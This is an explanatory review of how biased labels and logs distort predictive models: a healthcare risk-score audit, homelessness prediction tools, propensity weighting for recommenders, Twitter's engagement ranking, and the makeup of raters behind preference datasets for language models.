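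The group of records where the score was too low included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients' records. Within that group, the score understated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients. Correcting the score for very sick patients regardless of race would therefore help many Black patients but leave the 0.61 gap.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label. Replacing the cost label with the number of conditions shrank the overall gap between Black and white patients by 0.47 conditions and left a gap of 0.13. It also removed a gap between women and men, which the 2019 study had not looked for. The model with the cost label overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, in every pocket. The same gap in the commercial score was only 0.11, so the larger figure applies to the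 rebuilt model and not the product. The rebuilt model's gap may be larger because it predicted the logarithm of costs, which magnifies the difference between spending nothing and spending a little. That would raise the scores of any group that sees doctors more often. The records are synthetic, so the sizes of these gaps may differ for the real patients.

### What the manufacturer did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their finished analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. The company counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned further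 improvements for a later version.

The study did not name the company, but Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, in a statement to the US Senate Finance Committee. UnitedHealth was less forthcoming about the bias in public, where it thanked the researchers for their "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company that it must either show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the same Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms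 his team had studied were still in use. His written testimony does not say whether Impact Pro was one of them.

UnitedHealth also argued that the score was just one input and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The hospital's enrollment records can be used to test this. Of the patients it enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked the same number at random from patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected very little of the bias. Doctors elsewhere may have done better, since an industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that good practice is to combine several kinds of information. The company's replication shows that the bias in the score was not limited to one hospital.

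### Whether cost was the right target

Developers had good reasons to predict cost. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that patients with high future costs might benefit most. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data is also convenient because it appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

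A programme can save money only on costs that it can prevent. Some patients will need an expensive treatment regardless, and extra appointments with a nurse will not make it cheaper. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care management does not reduce overall spending. It mainly prevents emergencies, while raising spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs are therefore a better test of the models than total costs. On this test, the total-cost model had almost no advantage over the health model: its top group accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, against 18.2% for the health model's. The top group chosen by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5%, and 21.0% of that group was Black. Total cost was thus a poor choice even for a hospital that cared only about money, assuming the programme could prevent a fair share of those emergencies.

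None of the three labels records how much the programme would help a particular patient. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. Testing this would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

Total cost is the right target for an insurer setting next year's budget, and the score predicted it with little racial bias. The problem arises when a hospital uses the same score to judge who needs help. Obermeyer argued in his testimony that developers should not be able to sell a cost prediction as a measure of "health needs", and that many were doing so.

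### Diagnoses also depend on access

The audit's own measure of need also depends on access, because a chronic condition enters the records only if a clinician diagnoses it. If Black patients had less access to doctors, their conditions might be missing too, and a model trained to predict recorded conditions would inherit part of the bias.

The true gap was therefore probably larger than the audit found. Suppose the hospital had recorded 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients' conditions. The recorded averages at the 97th percentile, 3.8 for white patients and 4.8 for Black patients, would then correspond to true averages of about 4.2 and 6.0, a gap of 42% instead of 26%. For the gap to disappear, the hospital would have had to record Black patients' conditions far more completely, for example 95% of them against 75% for white patients. That is unlikely but possible.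 Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year (4.3 against 4.9), but they had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which also produce diagnoses.

The laboratory results are somewhat reassuring because the result of a blood test does not depend on a doctor's opinion, but a doctor still has to order the test. If doctors tested Black patients only when they seemed very ill, the results would exaggerate the gap. Everyone in the sample was insured and had a primary-care doctor, so the study could not measure the needs of people who never reached one.

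A survey that tests all its participants avoids most of these problems. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had such data on 18,000 adults from the national health survey, so they could also train diabetes models on the label that combined blood tests with diagnoses.

A model trained on this better label, using only age and body mass index, estimated a risk of 1.15% for some Asian patients whose actual rate was close to 2%. Adding race and ethnicity corrected the estimate, but the model trained on diagnoses alone still underestimated risk with the same inputs.

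These errors matter because patients generally benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. They could also persist, because if a clinic used the diagnosis-trained scores to decide whom to screen, many people it wrongly passed over would stay undiagnosed and count as healthy in the next round of training data.

### Correcting for the missing diagnoses

A developer who has only diagnoses can still correct for the missing ones, given outside information on how many there are. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) did this for differences in insurance status, using a published estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

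Their model has two layers. In the first, a patient's characteristics determine a score s for the likely severity of the disease. In the second, severity leads to a diagnosis only if it clears an extra hurdle t, which is higher for people without insurance. Leaving aside a small term for how readily each person sees a doctor, this gives

P(diabetes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

P(diagnosis) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)))

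Diagnosis rates alone cannot determine t, because a low rate could mean either little disease or a high hurdle, so Mikhaeil and colleagues calculated t from published figures. About 14% of adults have diabetes, which corresponds to an s of about −1.8. If doctors have diagnosed 84% of cases among the insured, 11.8% of insured adults have a diagnosis, which requires a t of about 0.21. If they have diagnosed 71% of cases among the uninsured, 9.9% of uninsured adults have a diagnosis, which requires a t of about 0.38.

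With t fixed, the model can learn s from diagnoses and then report the probability of diabetes rather than the probability of a diagnosis. Suppose 10% of a certain group of patients have a diagnosis. The model estimates that about 12% of the group have diabetes if they are insured, and 14% if they are uninsured.

The researchers tested the model on the national survey data, using the blood tests only to check the results. Its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true labels, for both insured and uninsured people. Ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated risk in both groups. Adding insurance status as an input worsened the underestimate for uninsured people, as expected from the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues on extra inputs. The correction raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 85.8% to 86.2%, so a developer who looked at that figure alone might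 not have thought it worthwhile.

This test was favourable because the published rates covered the same country and nearly the same years as the data. A developer with worse information would get worse results. The model assumes that doctors never diagnose diabetes by mistake and that the cases they miss are mostly mild. It corrects only for insurance, so if two insured patients differ in how far they live from a clinic, or in how seriously doctors take their symptoms, the model still treats a missed diagnosis as equally likely for both.

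### Homelessness, where nobody has the equivalent of a blood test

For many social services, no separate measure exists. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*. The county gives rental assistance to some tenants facing eviction, in the order they apply. The researchers predicted which tenants would become homeless within a year, so that the county could instead approach the 100 at highest risk each month.

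Applications for help were a poor measure of need. In each monthly group, about 50 of the roughly 75 tenants who became homeless had never applied. One of the best models identified 28% of those the existing process missed. About 20% of the tenants on its lists became homeless, compared with 2% of all tenants facing eviction.

But "became homeless" here means that someone used a homelessness service, such as a shelter. People who slept in cars, on friends' sofas or on the street without using any service count as housed. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the problem is modest in Allegheny County because its winters drive people into shelters. In a count by the county, 83% of homeless people were in shelters. However, that figure comes from a single day, and people staying with friends are hard to count. It also doesn't show whether some groups avoid shelters more than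 others.

That last gap limits the fairness check. The researchers found that their two best models identified a larger share of the Black tenants who became homeless than of the white ones, as they had intended, but they had to calculate both shares from service records. As Modenesi and colleagues note, an audit against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. Suppose 100 tenants in each of two groups become homeless, and 80 from the first group use shelters but only 40 from the second. If a model finds 20 of the 80 and 10 of the 40, and none of the tenants who stay away from shelters, it has found 25% of each group according to the records, but it has actually found 20% of the first group and 10% of the second.

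The model's inputs had a related weakness. The most useful ones were past contacts with shelters and mental-health services, so the model worked best for people the county already had records on. It found 55% of the people who became homeless again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time.

A developer without a blood test or good published figures can still try a range of assumptions and see how much the predictions change. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend this for crime, where no one can know the true rate and arrests depend on where police patrol. In their simulations, the two-layer approach worked well when they gave it the correct relationship between neighbourhood and crime, but its predictions were again systematically wrong by neighbourhood when that relationship was wrong.

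A correction is hard to judge without a separate measure of need, as a second tool in Allegheny County shows. The tool ranks people who are already homeless for supportive housing. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool predicts jail stays, hospital stays for mental-health or addiction crises, and frequent emergency-room visits. It counts the hospital and emergency care only if Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for it. Someone in great danger on the street could have none of these records.

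The county tries to allow for limited records. If someone is new to its database, or is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services, staff also ask a set of survey questions. The person gets whichever score is higher, so the survey can raise their score but not lower it. White clients were about twice as likely to get the survey, largely because the county had less data on them.

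Cheng and colleagues found no racial gap in who received services among clients scored from records alone. Among those who took the survey, white clients were much more likely to receive services, partly because more of them qualified on other grounds, such as being veterans. Overall, the gap between Black and white clients did not shrink after the county replaced its old questionnaire with the new tool.

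The survey may have corrected an underestimate of white clients' needs or given those clients an undeserved advantage. The developers' validation cannot show which, because it used the same jail and hospital outcomes as the main model.

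## Recommender logs and experiments that change what people are shown

A website can show people items at random and record how they respond, including to items its usual recommendations would have hidden. A hospital could rarely justify such an experiment. Several companies and research groups have released data from these website experiments, so outsiders can check how misleading ordinary logs are, at least for songs, coats and short videos.

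### Why an item has no click

A missing click may mean that someone rejected an item or that they never came across it. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an alternative-rock fan who has never played certain Radiohead songs. The fan may not know them, so a recommender that counts the missing plays as dislike will hold back songs it should suggest. Location matters too, because a New Yorker has probably never had the chance to visit a given restaurant in Las Vegas but may have decided against one they haven't visited in New York.

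Position on the page affects exposure even among the items a system selects. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate the observed effect of an item's rank n on clicks as n^−0.8, so an item in tenth place gets about 16% as many clicks as it would in first place. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, attribute part of this effect to users' trust in the top of the list, which also makes clicks less reliable, since people may click on a top item that doesn't interest them much.

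Popular items also have an advantage, because users are more likely to have come across them. The recommender running at the time chose much of what users saw, usually based on even earlier clicks.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a film service has 1,000 users. It shows film A to 900 of them and gets 180 clicks, and it shows film B to 100 and gets 40. A recommender that goes by raw counts would favour A, although 40% of the users who saw B clicked on it and only 20% of those who saw A did. Dividing the clicks by the share of users who saw each film gives

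A: 180 / 0.9 = 200

B: 40 / 0.1 = 400

These numbers estimate how many users would have clicked if the service had shown the film to everyone.

The *propensity* is the probability that a response enters the log, and dividing by it is inverse propensity weighting. Survey researchers and medical statisticians used the method long before Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommenders. For U users and I items, their estimator is

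estimate = (1 / (U × I)) × sum of δ(u, i) / P(u, i)

The sum covers only user-item pairs (u, i) with a recorded response. P(u, i) is the propensity, and δ(u, i) is the quantity the developer wants to average, such as 1 for a click or the error in a predicted rating.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the service repeated the same random exposure many times. A pair enters the sum with probability P and then contributes δ/P, so its average contribution is P × δ/P = δ, as if the service had recorded every response. This holds only if the propensities are correct and none of them is zero. If the service never shows film B to users over 60, it has no clicks from them to weight.

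The propensities also have to be right for each user, not just on average. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users would click on film B if they saw it, and the service shows it to 16% of them and 6% of the other 600. The film still reaches 100 users, but now 64 of them click. Dividing 64 by the overall rate of 10% gives 640, the same kind of error as in the click model. Dividing each click by its own propensity of 16% gives the correct total of 400.

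Small propensities make the estimate unstable. Suppose the service shows film B to each user with a probability of 10%, and 400 users would click if they saw it. The number of clicks will typically be within about 6 of the expected 40. Each click adds 10 to the estimate, so the estimate will typically be within about 60 of 400. If the probability is 1%, only 4 clicks are expected and each adds 100 to the estimate, so the typical error is about 200.

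Developers often reduce the random variation by setting a floor on the propensities. With a floor of 2%, each of those clicks would count 50 times instead of 100. That halves the variation, but it also halves the average estimate, to 200. Developers can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs, which usually reduces the variation but adds a small bias.

To test the method against a known answer, Schnabel and colleagues used a model to fill in all the missing ratings in a film dataset. They then revealed 5% of the ratings, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star one, which roughly matched the pattern in the original data. One flawed predictor gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one star. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively.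 On the revealed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked far better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

In that test, the researchers set the propensities themselves. When users choose what to watch and rate, developers have to estimate the propensities, and any errors distort the weighted results. If the film service thought that 20% of users had seen film B when only 10% had, its estimate for B would fall to 200, the same as for A. In further simulations, Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting with poor estimates was no worse than not weighting. But the simulated propensities depended only on the rating, as their estimation method assumed, and real ones are unlikely to be so simple.

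### Clicks without a record of exposure

To train a model, a developer needs examples of what users don't want as well as what they do, and a log that holds only clicks has no reliable negative examples. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* extends the weighting to this case. Let Y be 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, let θ be the probability of exposure, and let the loss be the penalty for a wrong prediction. Each pair of user and item then contributes

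(Y/θ) × loss if relevant + (1 − Y/θ) × loss if irrelevant

An unclicked pair counts as one negative example. A click on film B, where θ is 0.1, counts as ten positive examples and minus nine negative ones. The 40 clicks therefore give 400 positive examples and remove 360 of the 960 negative examples from users who didn't click, leaving 600. Training then proceeds as if 400 of the 1,000 users wanted the film and 600 did not.

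The method still needs θ, which the researchers estimated from popularity. In their main experiment, a song with 1% as many clicks as the most popular song would get an estimated exposure of 10%, the square root of 1%. This is crude, because a song that everyone heard and disliked would look the same as a song that hardly anyone heard.

Liang and colleagues treat exposure as a hidden variable and have the model infer it. In simplified form, let m be the probability that a user has seen an item, before looking at the clicks, and r the probability that they would click if they saw it. If they did not click, then

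P(saw it | no click) = m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)]

Suppose m, the model's initial probability that a user has seen a song, is 50%, and the user hasn't clicked on the song. If they would play it 90% of the time after seeing it, the probability that they have seen it falls to 9%, so the model mostly ignores the missing click. If they would play it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 47%, and the missing click counts for much more as evidence of dislike. The model uses these probabilities to revise its estimate of the user's tastes, then recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps. It can also use outside information about exposure, such as where a restaurant is.

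The method matched or beat a standard alternative on music plays, clicks on scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues, and adding information about location or text improved it further. All of these datasets recorded ordinary behaviour, and nobody had randomised what people saw. The model also depends heavily on its own estimates. If it wrongly infers that a user loves jazz, it will treat the jazz albums they ignored as albums they never saw.

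### Datasets with random or nearly complete exposure

Four public datasets allow a better test. For Yahoo! R3, users of a music service rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000, in a survey described in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012). For Coat, Schnabel and colleagues asked paid online workers to find the coat they most wanted in a simulated shop, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The other two come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *KuaiRec* by having the app show a group of users nearly every video in a fixed set. For *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) had the app replace some of its usual recommendations with random videos for about two weeks, without telling users.

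| Dataset | Ordinary records | Records from random or nearly complete exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 311,704 ratings by 15,400 users | 54,000 ratings by 5,400 of them |
| Coat | 6,960 ratings by 290 people | 4,640 ratings by the same people |
| KuaiRec | 12,530,806 records from 7,176 users | 4,676,570 records covering 99.6% of the pairs between 1,411 users and 3,327 videos |
| KuaiRand | 322,278,385 records from 27,285 users | 1,186,059 random videos shown to the same users |

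The Yahoo! survey showed that the ratings people volunteer are a skewed sample of their opinions. Users tended to rate songs they liked, and were more likely to rate songs they found particularly good or bad, according to a review of recommender biases by Chen and colleagues.

Schnabel and colleagues then measured how much this skew harms a model. They used matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each song by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. They trained it on the self-selected ratings, with and without weights, and tested it on the random ones. On Yahoo! R3, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, which lowers the typical error from about 1.4 stars to 1.0. The improvement on Coat was much smaller, from 1.202 to 1.093.

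Part of the gain on Yahoo! R3 may come from using random ratings, which a company that has never randomised anything would not have. The researchers set aside 5% of these ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities, because they showed how common each rating would be if users did not choose the songs. On Coat they estimated propensities only from characteristics of the workers and the coats, as such a company might, but the two datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the random ratings contributed.

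The method for clicks also did well on Yahoo! R3. Its ranking score for the top five songs, which gives more credit for placing good songs higher, was 20.4% better than that of Liang and colleagues' method. Among the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best alternative by 11.8%. But Liang's method did better when each method could pick only one of those songs, perhaps because the popularity-based estimates of exposure were the same for every user.

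### When the log picks the wrong model

Developers also use logs to decide which recommender is best. They hide some of the recorded clicks or ratings and check how well each model predicts them. Chaney and colleagues point out that this test favours models that resemble the recommender that produced the log. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found a large gap on the Coat dataset between evaluation on biased data and evaluation on an unbiased benchmark.

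Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, asked whether the usual tests at least rank models correctly. They trained about a hundred versions of common models on each of two datasets, then ranked them once with ordinary records and once with much fuller ones. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

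For MovieLens, a film-rating site, the fuller records came from 51 active users, who judged films that several algorithms had suggested. When the goal was to put films that users were very interested in among the top ten, τ was at most 0.29. A τ of 0.29 means that ranking two models by the log gives the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On KuaiRec, τ was negative in every test design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59, so the model that looked better in the ordinary records was usually the worse one. The model that did best on the fuller KuaiRec data never ranked higher than 27th in the ordinary tests.

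Unequal exposure is probably not the whole explanation. Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the causes, and they note that their KuaiRec tests ignored the order of events and that some models treated viewing times as ratings. The dataset's split may also matter. Its ordinary records leave out every user-video pair that appears in the fuller ones, so for about a fifth of the users, a model that recommended videos from the fuller set would get no credit for them in the ordinary test.

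Gao and colleagues, the KuaiRec team, isolated the effect of exposure in a more controlled experiment. They hid part of the fuller data in different ways and used the rest to test eight conversational recommenders, which can ask users about their interests before suggesting a video. When the remaining records favoured popular videos, a method that recommended the most popular ones scored well, but its score fell as the researchers restored the hidden records. In a more realistic version, where each user liked several videos, the ranking of the methods changed even when the researchers hid records at random. A developer with too few records can therefore misjudge the methods even when exposure is equal. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions corrected the rankings only in some cases.

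### The most active users

The experiments provide less evidence about people who rarely use a service. For KuaiRand, Kuaishou chose more than 200,000 users at random and inserted random videos into their recommendations with a fixed probability. The researchers then dropped everyone who had received fewer than ten random videos, which left 27,285 users, at most 14% of those chosen. Because the probability was fixed, the remaining users were mostly people who watched a lot. The dataset contains an average of about 11,800 ordinary recommendations for each of them in one month.

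KuaiRec has a similar limitation. Its creators looked for users who had already watched as many of the selected videos as possible, which favours active users and popular videos. They compared these users with all Kuaishou users on six characteristics, including age, location and operating system, and found no significant difference. However, none of the six measured how much people used the app.

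Ordinary tests also often leave out less active users, because researchers commonly delete users and items with few records. Parajuli and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this can remove a large share of users and make results look better, because algorithms do worse on the deleted cases. A recommender could therefore score well in published tests while serving occasional users badly. Random exposure does not solve this, since a website can only randomise what it shows to people who visit.

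### What happens when a system trains on its own results

A recommender's choices affect the next log, which trains the next recommender. Suppose the film service always shows the film with more clicks to 900 users and the other to 100. If film A starts ahead and click rates stay the same, A will get 180 clicks and film B 40 in every round, so B will never catch up.

The service can fix this with a small change to the rule, by dividing its 1,000 showings in proportion to the clicks in the previous round. B's click rate is twice A's, so the ratio of B's showings to A's then doubles every round. B gets 182 showings in the second round, 308 in the third, 471 in the fourth and 640 in the fifth. Whether retraining on raw clicks is harmful therefore depends on whether the service keeps showing less popular items often enough to learn about them.

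Chaney and colleagues simulated more complicated feedback loops. They created communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in each round. They compared four kinds of recommender, some trained once and some retrained every round, against random recommendations and an ideal system that knew exactly what each user would enjoy. Training on data that earlier recommendations had shaped made users' choices more alike without making users better off, and repeated retraining strengthened the effect. Users whose choices had converged more with those of others tended to benefit less from the recommendations.

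These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that every simulated user picks exactly one item per round, never repeats an item, and knows on average 98% of an item's value before choosing it. The researchers argue that different levels of activity would not change the results much. But because all the simulated users are equally active, the simulation cannot show whether heavy users pull recommendations towards their own tastes. The unequal losses must have another cause, possibly that some users' tastes are less common.

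Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui (2020), in *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery*, studied a similar loop mathematically. They define a user's "blind spot" as the groups of items that would interest the user but that they have never seen. The model assumes that users see only what the system recommends and give feedback on all of it, and that the system always ranks familiar groups above unfamiliar ones. Suppose a reader would enjoy ten genres and has seen four, and the system recommends three at a time. All three will come from the four familiar genres, so the other six stay in the blind spot.

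They proved that under these assumptions the average rate of discovery shrinks exponentially. The result depends mostly on the ranking assumption, which comes close to assuming that the system never recommends anything new. Many standard methods favour items similar to those a user has already seen, but a system designed to recommend unfamiliar items would violate the assumption.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

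Even a perfect estimate of how many people would click on a film does not show how many would be glad they had watched it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested for this gap on Twitter, which then ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

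In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers then showed each user both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see more like it.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological set, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm also selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

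The algorithm affected tweets' access to readers by changing which ones users would see first. A tweet ranked too low for anyone to reach could not collect the replies and retweets that might have raised its rank later. The algorithm also influenced the chronological set. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so past rankings partly determined whose tweets appeared in that set.

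The low ratings of the political tweets are mainly evidence of a problem with using engagement to measure value. The researchers asked about every tweet in both sets, so differences in exposure or missing responses can't explain why users disliked the algorithm's choices more. Even if Twitter had shown every tweet to every user and recorded every reaction, it could have ranked tweets people did not want above tweets they did. Inverse propensity weighting would not have helped, because it corrects for missing records of engagement, not for the difference between engagement and value.

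This division isn't exact. Twitter presumably trained the algorithm on logs with unequal exposure, so it may have shown some of the unwanted tweets because it predicted even engagement poorly. But people spent more time on the site, which suggests that this was not the main problem.

Access also limited who took part, because participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week, follow at least 50 accounts and install a browser extension. About 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The study provides little evidence about people who rarely used Twitter or had already left because they disliked what it showed them.

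A platform could ask users directly what they want, but Milli and colleagues note that it rarely observes such answers, whether from surveys or from buttons like "Do not recommend". To test how ranking by these answers might change what people see, they selected the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of roughly twenty in the study. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own ranking. It was less partisan mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side, but the study may have offered them few, because the algorithm had chosen about half of the available tweets for their predicted engagement.

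## Surveys of who supplies preference data

Preference data comes from asking people directly which answer they prefer, which avoids Twitter's problem of treating engagement as a sign of value. But only some people are asked, and the documentation of the main public datasets describes who they were and, in some cases, how much of the data a few of them supplied.

### Contractors, volunteers and visitors

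OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 40 contractors, and over 96% of its data was in English, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the contractors were mostly young, about half were in South-East Asia, and 90% had a university education. It found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

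OpenAI checked whether its results depended on these particular people. It hired a second group, who supplied no training data and took no screening test, and they ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT had therefore not just learned the quirks of its own raters. But the second group came from the same hiring companies as the original raters, so the checks provide little evidence about people those companies would never have recruited.

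A few contractors can supply much of the data even in a small team. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that 5 of 56 contractors provided about half of the data for OpenAI's model of the same name, which searched the web to answer questions. On average, each of the five supplied about ten times as much as each of the others.

How workers are paid can also affect whose preferences a dataset records. For its helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dataset, Anthropic relied on about 30 regular workers, half from the freelance site Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that they volunteered for more work and that paying them by the task encouraged quicker conversations.

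*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, an open dataset built by volunteers. More than 13,500 people wrote and rated messages in 35 languages, although English and Spanish dominate. The researchers attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. They also warn that a few "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the data, so the dataset probably over-represents their values and interests. The project encouraged heavy contributions with points and leaderboards.

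The project's demographic survey found that 89.1% of respondents were male and that their median age was 26. The project advertised the survey on its chat server, and only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers. The researchers acknowledge that active contributors were more likely to respond, so the survey results are skewed toward them, as the dataset is.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site did not pay visitors or require them to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that about 90,000 users had voted by January 2024 and that 77% of the conversations were in English. By April 2025, the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

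*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the site's public log up to August 2024. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes studied, about 28 times as many per person as everyone else. The count of people is approximate because the site derives each voter's identifier from a network address, so two people in one office may share an identifier and one person may have several. The log includes the language of each prompt but not the voter's age, sex or country, so nobody can use it to check how well the voters represent any population.

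### Recruited panels

Researchers have built two datasets specifically to widen the range of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Each filled in a detailed survey, then held up to about six conversations with models from a set of 21 and scored the replies. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Each had at least 300 people, which left an average of about 27 for each of the 33 other national samples. All participants spoke English, and the sample still overrepresented white, Western and educated people.

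For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset with 3,603 paid raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

| Dataset | Contributors | Judgements | Language | How evenly people contributed |
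|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 115 or 143 paid workers | 169,352 comparisons | English | Data not separated by rater |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | 461,292 quality ratings | 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish | A few people supplied a large share |
| Chatbot Arena, to August 2024 | 491,867 voter identifiers | 1,799,991 votes | 77% English in January 2024 | Top 1% cast 22% of the votes studied |
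| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | 27,172 comparisons | 99% English | Median of 19 comparisons each |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid raters | 233,319 comparisons | 34% English | Median of 67 comparisons each |

The two figures for HH come from later papers that disagree: Zhang and colleagues give 115 raters, and Chiang and colleagues give 143.

In both panels, the average number of comparisons per person is close to the median (18 in PRISM and 65 in Community Alignment), which suggests that no small group dominates. PRISM achieved this by giving everyone the same quota. A developer can therefore use quotas during data collection to largely prevent a few people from outweighing the rest, instead of correcting the imbalance afterwards. But a quota equalises influence only among people who join the panel.

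### Raters' experience with AI and their views of it

A panel that matches the public on a few characteristics can still differ from it on others, including its views of AI. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) used Prolific to recruit Americans who roughly matched the adult population on gender, age and political party. The participants were more optimistic about AI than the public. They also included fewer Hispanic people (6%, compared with 19% of adults) and fewer people who had left education by the end of middle school (1%, compared with 10%). Attitude to AI is an obvious characteristic to check when the task is to rate AI.

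PRISM reached some people with little experience of language models. When it ran in late 2023, 10% of participants were not familiar with them at all. About 84% had used one, either directly or inside another product, but only 7% reported using one every day and 21% every week. A dataset of chatbot users' own ratings would have left out the inexperienced participants.

Experience also seems to change how people judge answers. Chatbot Arena lets voters say that both answers are bad, and they did so in 17.1% of the votes Chen and colleagues studied. Voters who had cast at least ten votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to choose this option than less experienced voters in the same month. Standards also rose over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes increased by 1.71 percentage points a month, and people who first voted later were harsher from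 the start. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the trend.

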